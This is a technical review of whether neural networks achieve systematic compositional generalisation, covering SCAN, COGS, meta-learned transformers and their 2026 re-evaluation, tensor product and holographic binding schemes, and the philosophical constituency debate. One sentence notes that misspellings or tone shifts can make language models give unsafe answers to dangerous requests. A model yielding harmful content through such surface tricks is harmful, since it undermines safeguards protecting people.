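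| Commands missing from training | Best accuracy | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% | Weak |
| Those that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% | At least quasi |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% | Strong, without nesting |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | Strong, without nesting |

In the first test, one network still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, which makes that result better than it may look. In the last two tests, the training data included the bare command "turn left" or "jump", which made up about a tenth of the training, and other verbs in every kind of combination. The network still could not work out "jump twice", although it had learned what "run twice" means.

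"Turn left" was easier because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network was trained to produce it in many settings. JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that the network computed for each command using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Run" had a cosine of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", but the command closest to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15 with it. The network therefore did not apply what it had learned about the other verbs to "jump".

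One could object that the test is unfair, since nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With eight of them the network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network learned the pattern gradually, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" would need no examples of "jump twice". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addresses the same objection with tests that only recombine words the network has already seen in combinations, such as "jump around right" after training on "jump around left". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) says that recurrent networks did better on these tests, but still not systematically.

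High scores on SCAN can also be misleading. In the "turn left" test, a typical network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that simple models can do well on commands with a new verb even without access to the actions they have already produced, which suggests that some of the test requires little structure.

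SCAN is now mainly of historical interest, although replacing recurrent networks with transformers did not solve it. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) trained a small transformer with templates extracted from the data. It did much better than the same transformer without templates, but reached only 47.8% on the "jump" test and about 20% on "around right". In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) report over 99% on all the SCAN tests, but their transformer works with a separate module that extracts explicit rules and stores variable bindings. Many other methods come close to a perfect score, but Katrapati and Shrivastava point out that they need either extra training data or major changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

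### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, brought the test closer to English. Their networks translate sentences into logical formulas that state who did what:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

Here x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and x₁ is its agent. Each variable's number is the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero.

The training set has 24,155 examples and 21 kinds of deliberate gap, such as the word "hedgehog" appearing only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Transformers and recurrent networks got 96–99% of new sentences right when the sentences resembled the training set, but only 16–35% when they fell into the gaps. Results varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

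Almost all the correct answers were on tests of *lexical* generalisation, in which a familiar word appears in a new place within a familiar sentence structure. The networks scored close to zero on *structural* generalisation, in which the sentence structure is new. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, and the networks could not interpret "The cake on the table burned", where such a phrase is the subject. They also failed on clauses nested more deeply than in training, usually because they stopped too early. A transformer five times as large did no better.

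Later critics found some of the gaps too easy and others too hard. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that lexical generalisation in COGS amounts to filling in fixed templates. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces part of the structural failure to details of the notation that have nothing to do with meaning. One such detail is the numbering of variables. If phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, they always come late in the sentence, so a network can learn to expect high numbers with them. *ReCOGS* weakens this link and removes redundant symbols without changing what the formulas mean. Vegner and colleagues note that the same models then do much better on structural generalisation, and conclude that neither success nor failure on the original COGS reveals much about a model's systematicity.

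Ordinary transformers have also improved on the lexical part. The best average in 2020 was 35%, which works out at about 41% on the 18 lexical types, since the three structural types contributed almost nothing. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a plain transformer for comparison, and it got about 94% on the lexical types. The low scores of 2020 must therefore have come partly from how researchers set up and trained the networks, not only from the architecture.

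Neither test can show much about today's large language models. Hadley's grades depend on what a learner saw in training, and it is very hard to establish that a model trained on trillions of tokens has never seen a word in a given position. SCAN and COGS have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to networks they train themselves.

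### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper tries to train systematicity directly. In *meta-learning*, a network practises on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at solving new ones. Their version, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), uses a stream of tiny invented languages in which words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. This is the language they used to test both people and networks:

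| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | Red, green, blue | dax → RED |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | Alternate the colours on either side | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | Swap what comes before and after | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

A learner never sees these definitions. It gets 14 *study examples*, which pair phrases with their colours, and has to answer 10 new *queries*. One of the harder phrases is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "kiki" puts the colour of "lug", BLUE, before that sequence, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

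Each round of training, called an episode, works as follows:

1. A program invents a language with four colour words and three operations, and generates study examples and queries from it.
2. The network, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, receives a query together with all the study examples and produces a sequence of colours.
3. Backpropagation compares this sequence with the target and adjusts the weights.
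4. The next episode brings a different language, in which "dax" may be blue or may be an operation.

The meaning of "dax" will soon change, so memorising it is useless. Across 100,000 episodes, training rewards a general method for working out meanings from the study examples and combining them. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the network has to learn a new language from its study examples alone. The designers build no rules or variables into the network, so any symbol structure in it would be learned, although they use a symbolic grammar to generate its training data.

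Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same study examples and queries. The network's figures are for answers sampled in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that give every word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that keep the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

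The network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer, but these results come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The human-like errors are also less impressive than they seem, because Lake and Baroni deliberately added the same kinds of errors that people make to the training targets, at about the same rate.

They also measured how well various models predict people's answers, including the mistakes. Their network (log-likelihood −358.1, where closer to zero is better) did about as well as a symbolic model that had the correct rules and made human-like errors (−357.2). A symbolic model with random errors did worse (−538.8). So the data from this task rule out a model that follows rules rigidly, but they don't favour the network over a symbolic model with human biases.

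For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni changed the meanings of words from one episode to the next, which trains the network to treat words of the same type as interchangeable. The error rate fell to 0.22% on the "jump" test and 0.87% on the lexical part of COGS. The network still got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and COGS's new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works only if a new episode resembles the training episodes.

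### The 2026 re-evaluation

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, asked whether an MLC network applies rules or just puts new words into familiar patterns. They tested a copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer that they had trained themselves, a recurrent network trained in the same way, and three of the original networks.

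Their transformer answered 95.2% of the queries correctly on 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. But if we ignore which words stand for what, 178 of these languages used a combination of rule forms that had also occurred in training, and only one contained a rule form that was absent from training. Willkomm and colleagues therefore generated new languages and queries, changing one property at a time.

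Accuracy was lower on longer queries, even within the range of lengths used in training. The transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word queries, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word queries. The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 98.5% on two-word queries to 10.5% on eight-word queries. Accuracy also depended on how the query was divided. In seven-word queries with an operation like "kiki", the transformer got 74–78% right if one side had a single word, but only 36–51% if both sides had several.

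Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the rule. The transformer reached 95% on rules that combined familiar parts in a new way. The two networks scored only 13–45% on rules that put the operation word in an unfamiliar position, took three inputs instead of two, or ignored an input, although the study examples demonstrated these rules just as often. In another test, the examples implied that "dax" stood for both blue and yellow. Both networks could reproduce all the examples, but when given "dax" alone they answered with a single colour, which had been the correct form of answer for every colour word in training.

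The most serious failure involved two operations, one that swaps the two sides and one that keeps them in order. The study examples showed each operation alone and both combined, and allowed only one correct answer to each query. The researchers then tested three-step chains, with one operation at both ends and the other in the middle. The table shows the transformer's results for chains that began and ended with the operation listed first in the language's rules.

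| Chain | Both parts correct when posed separately | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, keep, swap | 98.8% | 0% |
| Keep, swap, keep | 100% | 2.6% |

The transformer responded as if all three operations were swaps in about 80% of its answers to the first kind of chain. The deliberate errors in Lake and Baroni's training data cannot explain this, because one of their networks trained without them failed in the same way.

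Lake and Baroni's defenders could reply that the 2023 paper predicted much of this, since it says the method fails on kinds of problem the network has not practised. Willkomm and colleagues agree that this applies to the collapse beyond eight words and the failures on unfamiliar rule forms. It does not obviously apply to the chains, whose lengths and rules were all within the range of the training data. A defender might answer that such chains were rare in training, since 76.5% of training queries used at most one operation. That may well explain the failure, but a defender who says so concedes the main point, because a learner that had the rules would not need to practise each way of chaining them.

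A stronger defence of the network is that people also make mistakes. Lake and Baroni claimed that its systematicity was human-like, not perfect, and people got nearly a fifth of the original queries wrong. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how people would do on the three-step chains. If people also mistook the chains for three swaps, the network's failure would count in its favour as a model of human thought.

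A defender could also say that a small network trained on a narrow range of languages is a poor test of the general idea. Willkomm and colleagues trained each version of their networks only once. They found that doubling the transformer's width added just 2.1 percentage points to its benchmark score, but they did not try the chains on the wider network. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides some independent support for meta-learning. It describes meta-trained networks that combine rules on unseen tasks and, like people, learn better when related examples come in blocks than when they are mixed together.

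Willkomm and colleagues reply that practising the failed chains would make one more structure familiar without teaching MLC to work out new ones. They propose training on a wider range of languages to see whether the failure disappears or merely moves to longer chains. They conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains open because MLC does not guarantee systematicity. That conclusion is right if the challenge is to guarantee systematicity, though symbol structure alone does not guarantee it either. Comparing MLC's systematicity with people's is a separate matter that would require giving people the new queries.

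### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the structure of mental representations, so even a perfect score would not have settled the original dispute. Vegner and colleagues complain that researchers often present tests of behaviour as answers to it. A test supports a conclusion about representations only if a learner without structured representations could not pass it, and that is hard to establish.

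By Hadley's definition, the hedgehog test in COGS requires strong systematicity, because the word "hedgehog" appears in a position it never had in training. Yet *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* says that filling in templates is enough to pass the test. Both claims can be true because Hadley's grades measure how new a sentence is, not what kind of mechanism can handle it.

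Vegner and colleagues describe a clear case of a model that performs well without a coherent representation. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it became excellent at predicting the next turn. But the street map implied by its predictions contained connections that do not exist, and far fewer of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to take detours.

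Failing a test of systematic generalisation does not prove that a network lacks the relevant structure. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems that combined several hidden variables. They could read the variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, try to measure the link between representation and behaviour. If a network treats "twice" as a general operation, the same transformation should turn its vector for "jump" into the one for "jump twice" and its vector for "walk" into the one for "walk twice". They train a small model to find this transformation and measure how far its predictions miss:

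error = average distance between Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)

Φ(e) is the network's vector for an expression *e*, ∘ joins two expressions, and ⋆ is the learned transformation of their vectors. An error of zero would mean that applying ⋆ to the vectors of two expressions gives exactly the vector of the joined expression.

An and Du trained small transformers on a language similar to SCAN and inserted varying numbers of meaningless words. The error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Because the meaningless words might have raised the error and lowered accuracy independently, they also trained networks to keep the error low, and accuracy on new combinations improved (p = 0.023). This is better evidence, but in that experiment they defined the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". The transformation received both vectors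 and only had to learn to average them, so a low error does not show that the network had learned what "twice" does.

### Judging networks by the standards applied to people

Griffiths and colleagues doubt that behaviour is good evidence for symbols in the mind. They argue that we should judge networks by the same standards as people, and that by those standards networks now show compositionality, productivity and human-like *inductive biases*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another.

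Griffiths and colleagues base their case for compositionality partly on MLC, which their co-author Lake helped to develop. The 2026 results weaken that part of the case. The rest concerns large language models, which can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. Griffiths and colleagues call some of this evidence anecdotal, but it is hard to reconcile with Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of a mind that has one thought but lacks closely related ones.

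The evidence for productivity is more quantitative. GPT-2, an early language model, produced mostly grammatical output, and about 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. However, many networks fail on sequences longer than those in their training data. Limited memory is the usual explanation for why people get lost in deeply nested sentences, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that it may also explain some of these failures.

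Inductive biases are the weakest part of the case. A person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions and are much less capable when trained on only as much text as a person gets. Meta-learning can strengthen a network's biases enough for it to learn artificial languages from a few examples. But the network acquires those biases from a long series of practice problems that researchers design, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that children do not learn this way.

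Griffiths and colleagues concede other failures. Misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. Common patterns in the training data can override systematic reasoning, and image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. People have related weaknesses, such as letting their beliefs about the world distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap in compositionality between networks and people, but they consider it smaller than ever.

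Their proposal to keep symbols at Marr's computational level gives symbols a substantial role, because we can't explain why a network completes a proof or a program correctly without knowing which symbolic system it approximates, even if its internal workings are different. Training on the products of such systems also seems essential to the networks' success. Networks trained on amounts of language closer to what a child hears, and on video recorded from a child's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. It is unclear whether they need more experience with symbolic systems or a different way of learning.

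## How a vector can hold a structured expression

Behavioural tests do not show how a network could store a structured sentence. Adding up the vectors for its words loses the information about who does what. If cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), the two nouns sum to (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and adding a vector for "chase" changes both sums by the same amount. The *binding problem* is how to record which filler goes with which role, as well as the fillers themselves. It also arises outside language. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, points out that if a network adds colour vectors to shape vectors, a red circle and a blue triangle have the same total as a red triangle and a blue circle.

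Most early networks avoided the problem by giving each role its own pool of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven pools of input units, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compares such pools to the registers of a computer. Separate pools keep the fillers apart, but a network with seven pools cannot represent an eighth letter. Smolensky wanted a code that spreads both roles and fillers over shared units.

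### The tensor product

Smolensky starts by describing a structure as an unordered set of role-filler pairs. "Cats chase dogs" becomes cats as subject, chase as verb and dogs as object. Since each pair includes its role, nothing is lost if the network combines the pairs by adding them, which ignores their order. The network still needs a vector for each pair. Adding the role vector to the filler vector would not help, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same total for both sentences. Smolensky multiplies them instead. The *tensor product*, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler vector *f* by every number in the role vector *r*, and the code for the whole structure is the sum of these products:

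s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

We represent subject as (1, 1) and object as (1, −1), and leave out the verb for now. The product of cats and subject has four numbers, arranged in a grid with one row for each number in the filler (cats) and one column for each number in the role (subject). In the table, semicolons separate the rows.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the two nouns | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
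| Subject's filler ⊗ subject | [1 1; 2 2] | [3 3; 1 1] |
| Object's filler ⊗ object | [3 −3; 1 −1] | [1 −1; 2 −2] |
| Code for the sentence | [4 −2; 3 1] | [4 2; 3 −1] |
| Code × (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 2) = cats | (3, 1) = dogs |
| Code × (0.5, −0.5) | (3, 1) = dogs | (1, 2) = cats |

The codes differ even though the plain sums are the same. The last two rows show how to get the words back, which Smolensky calls *unbinding*. The vector (0.5, 0.5) retrieves the subject because its dot product with subject is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while its dot product with object is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Multiplying the code by this vector therefore keeps one copy of the subject's filler and none of the object's. A network can do this with one unit for each cell of the grid, and the same circuit can both bind and unbind.

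Using a separate pool of units for each role is a special case of the tensor product. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the code for "cats chase dogs" is [1 3; 2 1], whose columns are the vectors for cats and dogs. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network used another special case. It encoded words as overlapping triples of sounds, so the vowel in "weed" fills the role "between *w* and *d*".

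### When retrieval is exact

Smolensky proves that unbinding is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There can be no more independent vectors than dimensions, so the two-dimensional role vectors in the example allow only two roles. Suppose we add the verb with the role vector (1, 0), which is half of subject plus half of object. Any vector whose dot product is 1 with subject and 0 with object has a dot product of 0.5 with verb, so reading out the subject returns cats plus half of chase. Adding a third number to each role vector would allow three independent roles.

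A network can also skip working out the unbinding vectors and multiply by the role vector itself. This returns the right filler, apart from its size, when the role vectors are at right angles. In the example, multiplying by (1, 1) gives (2, 4), which is twice cats. At other angles the wrong fillers leak in. The amount of wrong filler *j* for each unit of the correct filler *i* is

leak = cos θ × (length of rⱼ ÷ length of rᵢ)

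where θ is the angle between the two role vectors. If object were (1, 0) instead of (1, −1), this would be one half, and reading out the subject would return twice cats plus dogs.

Smolensky also calculates that, for random role vectors of length 1, the average leak between two roles is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions it is about 8%, and the leaks add up to as much as the correct signal at about 13 roles. With 1,000 dimensions this takes about 41 roles. He considers these estimates conservative, since leaks with opposite signs partly cancel. The code therefore gets gradually less accurate as more roles are filled, whereas a set of separate pools works perfectly until it is full and then has to drop something.

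When a network adds the codes for two sentences, binding does not preserve which words came from which sentence. Adding the codes for "cats chase dogs" and "birds eat worms" gives the same total as adding those for "cats chase worms" and "birds eat dogs". Smolensky gives a version of this example with pairs of letters, and notes that roles defined by neighbouring items, such as "before *b*", can prevent the confusion. But such roles have trouble with repeated items, so the choice of roles depends on the task.

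### Transforming a sentence without taking it apart

A network can process these codes without first retrieving the words. If we multiply the grid for "cats chase dogs" by [1 0; 0 −1], its second column changes sign:

[4 −2; 3 1] × [1 0; 0 −1] = [4 2; 3 −1]

The result is the code for "dogs chase cats". The multiplication swaps the vectors for subject and object, so it swaps the subject and object of any sentence encoded this way, even if the sentence contains words that are new to the network. Marcus's binary-number networks failed to learn this kind of operation, which applies to every value of a variable. The example shows that a network can contain such an operation, but we chose the matrix by hand, so it doesn't show that training would produce one.

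Smolensky proves more general results for lists and trees. Taking the left or right branch of a tree and joining two trees into a bigger one are basic operations of the programming language LISP, and each can be done with a single linear operation, in which every output is a weighted sum of inputs. He expects networks to process a whole structure at once by satisfying many soft constraints. He does not want them to run LISP programs one step at a time, and he warns that networks which merely implement symbolic systems would be "just as brittle".

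### The cost of nesting

In "birds know that cats chase dogs", a whole clause fills the object role. The obvious way to encode this is with another tensor product, so the code for cats becomes cats ⊗ subject ⊗ object, meaning the subject of the clause that is the object. Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code by the length of a role vector. If filler vectors have *n* numbers, role vectors have *m* and the structure has *d* levels, the code needs n × mᵈ numbers. With 100-number words and 10-number roles, a simple sentence needs 1,000 numbers, a sentence within a sentence needs 10,000, and four levels need a million. "Birds" and "cats" are also encoded in arrays with different numbers of dimensions, which a network cannot simply add.

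Smolensky's treatment of trees avoids the mismatch by giving every position its own role vector. But the number of positions doubles with each level, and exact retrieval from trees of unlimited depth requires infinitely many dimensions. Plate notes that Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth, such as four levels. People also have trouble following deeply nested sentences, so a limit may not be a drawback in a model of the mind. The number of dimensions would still be large well before the limit.

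### Codes of fixed size

Plate keeps the size constant by compressing the tensor product. He binds a role vector *c* to a filler vector *x* with *circular convolution*, written ⊛, which produces a vector *t* of the same length:

tⱼ = c₀xⱼ + c₁xⱼ₋₁ + … + cₙ₋₁xⱼ₋ₙ₊₁

The subscripts wrap around, so position −1 is the last position. The operation amounts to forming the tensor product and adding its cells along diagonals that wrap around the edge of the grid. In the earlier example, [4 −2; 3 1] shrinks to (4 + 1, −2 + 3) = (5, 1), while the code for the swapped sentence shrinks to (3, 5). The two codes still differ, and each is half the size of its tensor product. A clause's code now has as many numbers as a word's, so the clause can fill a role in a larger sentence, which can itself fill a role in another. Plate calls these codes *holographic reduced representations*, because memories based on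 convolution resemble holograms in how they store information.

To retrieve a filler, the network convolves the code with a copy of the role vector in which the elements after the first are in reverse order. The result is noisy because compression has lost information. With two-element vectors it is useless, because reading out the subject gives (6, 6) for one sentence and (8, 8) for the other, which point in the same direction. The method needs vectors with hundreds or thousands of elements, drawn at random with an average of zero. Decoding then multiplies each element of the filler by the sum of the squares of the role's elements, which is close to 1, and adds many products of unrelated random numbers, which largely cancel. The noise left in each element is about as big as the signal, but the vector as a whole is much closer to the right filler than to an unrelated one.

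The network therefore needs a *clean-up memory*, which stores the vector for every known item and returns the one closest to the noisy result. Plate tested this with 512-element vectors, in which similar items, such as people, shared some features. He measured closeness by the dot product, which is about 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated items.

| Sentence | Role read out | Closest item | Next closest |
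|---|---|---|---|
| Mark ate the fish | Eater | Mark, 0.62 | John, 0.47 |
| Mark ate the fish | Thing eaten | The fish, 0.69 | Fish in general, 0.44 |
| Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish | Eater, read directly | Mark, 0.27 | Paul, 0.23 |
| John ate | Thing eaten | Food, 0.07 | The bread, 0.06 |

The right answer scores highest every time, though only by a small margin in the nested sentence, and the very low scores in the last row correctly indicate that the role is empty. The network can do better on the nested sentence with an extra step, in which it retrieves the whole clause "Mark ate the fish" and cleans it up before reading out the eater.

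The clean-up memory used in this extra step can return only clauses it already contains, whereas people constantly understand clauses they have never met. This limitation matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. A network could store each new clause, as Plate suggests for long sequences, or it could read the words out directly and tolerate more noise. Both options have drawbacks, and the number of pairs one vector can hold grows only about in proportion to its length. Plate estimates that a 512-element vector can comfortably hold three pairs chosen from 1,024 items. The full tensor product of two 512-element vectors would need 262,144 numbers, and one more level of nesting would need about 134 million.

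In return, the codes keep the main advantage of distributed representations, since similar sentences get similar vectors. In Plate's test, the vector for "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with the vector for "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with the vector for "the fish saw John", which has the same words. A network can use such similarities without decoding the vectors.

Circular convolution also gives the same result in either order, so the agent of the object can be indistinguishable from the object of the agent. Giving each verb its own role vectors mostly prevents this, and Plate describes variants in which order matters.

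Holographic codes belong to a family called *vector symbolic architectures*, whose members bind vectors in different ways but keep them the same length. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes a version in which multiplying by a variable a second time undoes the binding:

variable × variable × value = value

This is exact if the network multiplies element by element and every element is 1 or −1, since each element of the variable then squares to 1. Adding several pairs still creates noise. The variable can itself be a complex structure, because it is a vector like any other.

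Binding methods that produce smaller codes may need longer filler and role vectors. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tests how well different kinds of binding describe the vectors inside recurrent networks trained on sequences of digits. Tensor products worked when each filler and role had 20 numbers, but element-by-element multiplication and circular convolution did not. With 60 numbers, element-by-element multiplication did about as well as the tensor product, while convolution captured only one of two workable sets of roles. A code of 60 numbers is still far smaller than the tensor product's 20 × 20 = 400, though these experiments were preliminary.

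### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), deny that Smolensky's vectors have constituents in the classical sense. On their definition, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought* (1997), one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes "cats", but the vector for cats, (1, 2), is not a row or column of the sentence's code, [4 −2; 3 1]. The vector for dogs, (3, 1), does match the second row, but this is a coincidence, and it is not a row or column of the code for the swapped sentence, [4 2; 3 −1]. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that because the vector for cats isn't there, it can't cause anything, so the network's processing cannot depend on it, even though the sentence's vector may represent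 a structure that includes cats.

They also object that a vector has no unique set of parts. The grid [4 −2; 3 1] is the sum of cats ⊗ subject and dogs ⊗ object, but also of (4, 3) ⊗ (1, 0) and (−2, 1) ⊗ (0, 1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that written sentences have the same problem. "Jack loves Jill" could be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and it divides into three words only for a mechanism that treats spaces as boundaries. In the same way, a network's wiring determines which role vectors it uses. This is a good answer for a network that someone has designed, but nobody knows the role vectors of a trained network in advance, and a researcher who finds a decomposition that fits still has to show that the network uses it.

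The causal objection is harder to assess, but changing the role vectors makes it seem weaker than it did at first. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sentence is [1 3; 2 1], and both words appear as its columns. Switching to (1, 1) and (1, −1) hides the words without losing any information. Smolensky points out that if all units are linear, networks with local and distributed role vectors can behave in exactly corresponding ways. It would be odd if the word "cats" could have effects in one of these networks but not in the other. The correspondence breaks down for nonlinear units, which practically all useful networks have, and damage and learning affect the two codes differently even in linear networks. So how a network stores the parts matters, but the example gives no reason to think that hidden parts can't have effects.

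The swap of subject and object also counts against the objection. Its result depends on which word was the subject, even though no step of the calculation unbinds "cats" or "dogs". Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the four activations alone caused the result, and that "cats as subject" is merely our description of them. But the same is true of a conventional computer, where voltages cause the result and "cats" is our description of them.

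Aydede thinks that Fodor and McLaughlin can only mean that explicit parts are necessary in fact, since logic does not require them, and that they hardly argue for this. He considered the question open in 1997, although Chalmers had already claimed that his own active-to-passive network was a working counterexample. Aydede's main point is that Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system without specifying how it must store the parts of its representations. A tensor product network that met the definition would therefore be a symbol system, though an unfamiliar kind. If he is right, Smolensky's network could explain systematicity, but it would not be an alternative to symbols.

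Guarini agrees that tensor products can explain systematicity but denies that a network using them would be a symbol system. A classical machine works by manipulating constituents. If the network has none, its steps cannot match the machine's one for one, so it doesn't implement the machine. Critics also complain that connectionists could just as easily build an unsystematic network. Guarini replies that this is true of networks in general, but that a tensor product network with vectors for Jack, Jill, loving and the roles can form "Jill loves Jack" as easily as "Jack loves Jill". His reply leaves open why a brain or a trained network would have this architecture.

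Neither side conceded. *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997) gave only a partial answer to a 67-page reply by Smolensky. In the subtitle of *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) said that Smolensky's solution "still doesn't work". *On being systematically connectionist* reports no known case of a major classicist conceding the point in print.

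Aydede and Guarini partly disagree about what to call the same network. The practical question is how closely the network's behaviour follows the symbolic description, which can be worked out mathematically. If the role vectors are independent and unbinding is exact, a symbolic description of what the network stores is complete, just as a Pascal program fully describes its compiled code. If there are too many roles for the available dimensions, or the codes are compressed, the description is only approximate. Errors should then become more common as sentences get longer, nesting gets deeper or roles get more alike.

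Researchers can also test directly whether part of a code affects a network's behavior. Adding (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject to the code for "cats chase dogs" gives [6 0; 2 0], the code for "dogs chase dogs". If McCoy and colleagues are right that trained networks use codes of this kind, making the corresponding change inside a network should cause it to behave as if its input had been "dogs chase dogs".

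## Symbol structure found inside trained networks

McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind inside a trained language model, and the model usually behaved as if its input had changed. Nobody designed the model to have roles and fillers, so it must have learned any that it has. They had first run a simpler test, replacing a network's vectors with the output of a tensor product formula and checking whether the network still worked.

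### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. Their running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and where, but nothing about the 64 numbers shows how. DISCOVER works as follows:

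1. The researchers choose a *role scheme*, which assigns a role to every letter. The role might be the letter's position from the left.
2. They build a second model that can only produce tensor product codes. It has an adjustable vector for each letter and each role, and it multiplies and adds them in the usual way. A final linear transformation stretches and rotates the result to the size and shape of the network's own vectors.
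3. They train this second model to match the network's vectors as closely as possible.
4. They feed its vectors to the network's decoder and count how often the decoder still produces the whole list correctly.

The decoder is not used in the third step, so its accuracy in the fourth is an independent test of the formula. For the reversing network, the best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, such as "first from the left and third from the right". With these roles, the decoder got at least 99.98% of lists right in each of ten copies of the network. Positions from the right alone did nearly as well, but positions from the left alone did badly, which makes sense because the network has to start with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role also failed.

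McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four network designs, including transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks without attention), and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving letters from the two ends of a list. With two-ended roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The lowest, 97.3%, came from a transformer on the reversing task whose decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors.

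A sufficiently flexible formula could fit almost anything, but this one is quite restricted. If the roles are positions from the left, the codes have to satisfy equations such as

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

because each letter in each position contributes a fixed amount. An arbitrary set of vectors would not obey this. More adjustable numbers did not guarantee a better fit either. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours, like those in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, allow 729 roles against 21 for two-ended positions, yet they did worse in every case.

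The method can also detect when order matters less. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, a formula that ignored their original order fitted reasonably well. Even the best role scheme reached only 87.1% for the standard transformer on this task, so the method does not always give high scores.

### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, since each layer produces one vector per token. McCoy and colleagues therefore began with the full stop, the first token whose vector could contain information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector, then gave it DISCOVER's version of that vector. They did this at five layers of seven models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen3.

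| Text before the full stop | Exact reconstruction from the model's vector | From DISCOVER's vector |
|---|---|---|
| "The spy helped the poet" and similar | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Usually above 85% | About the same |
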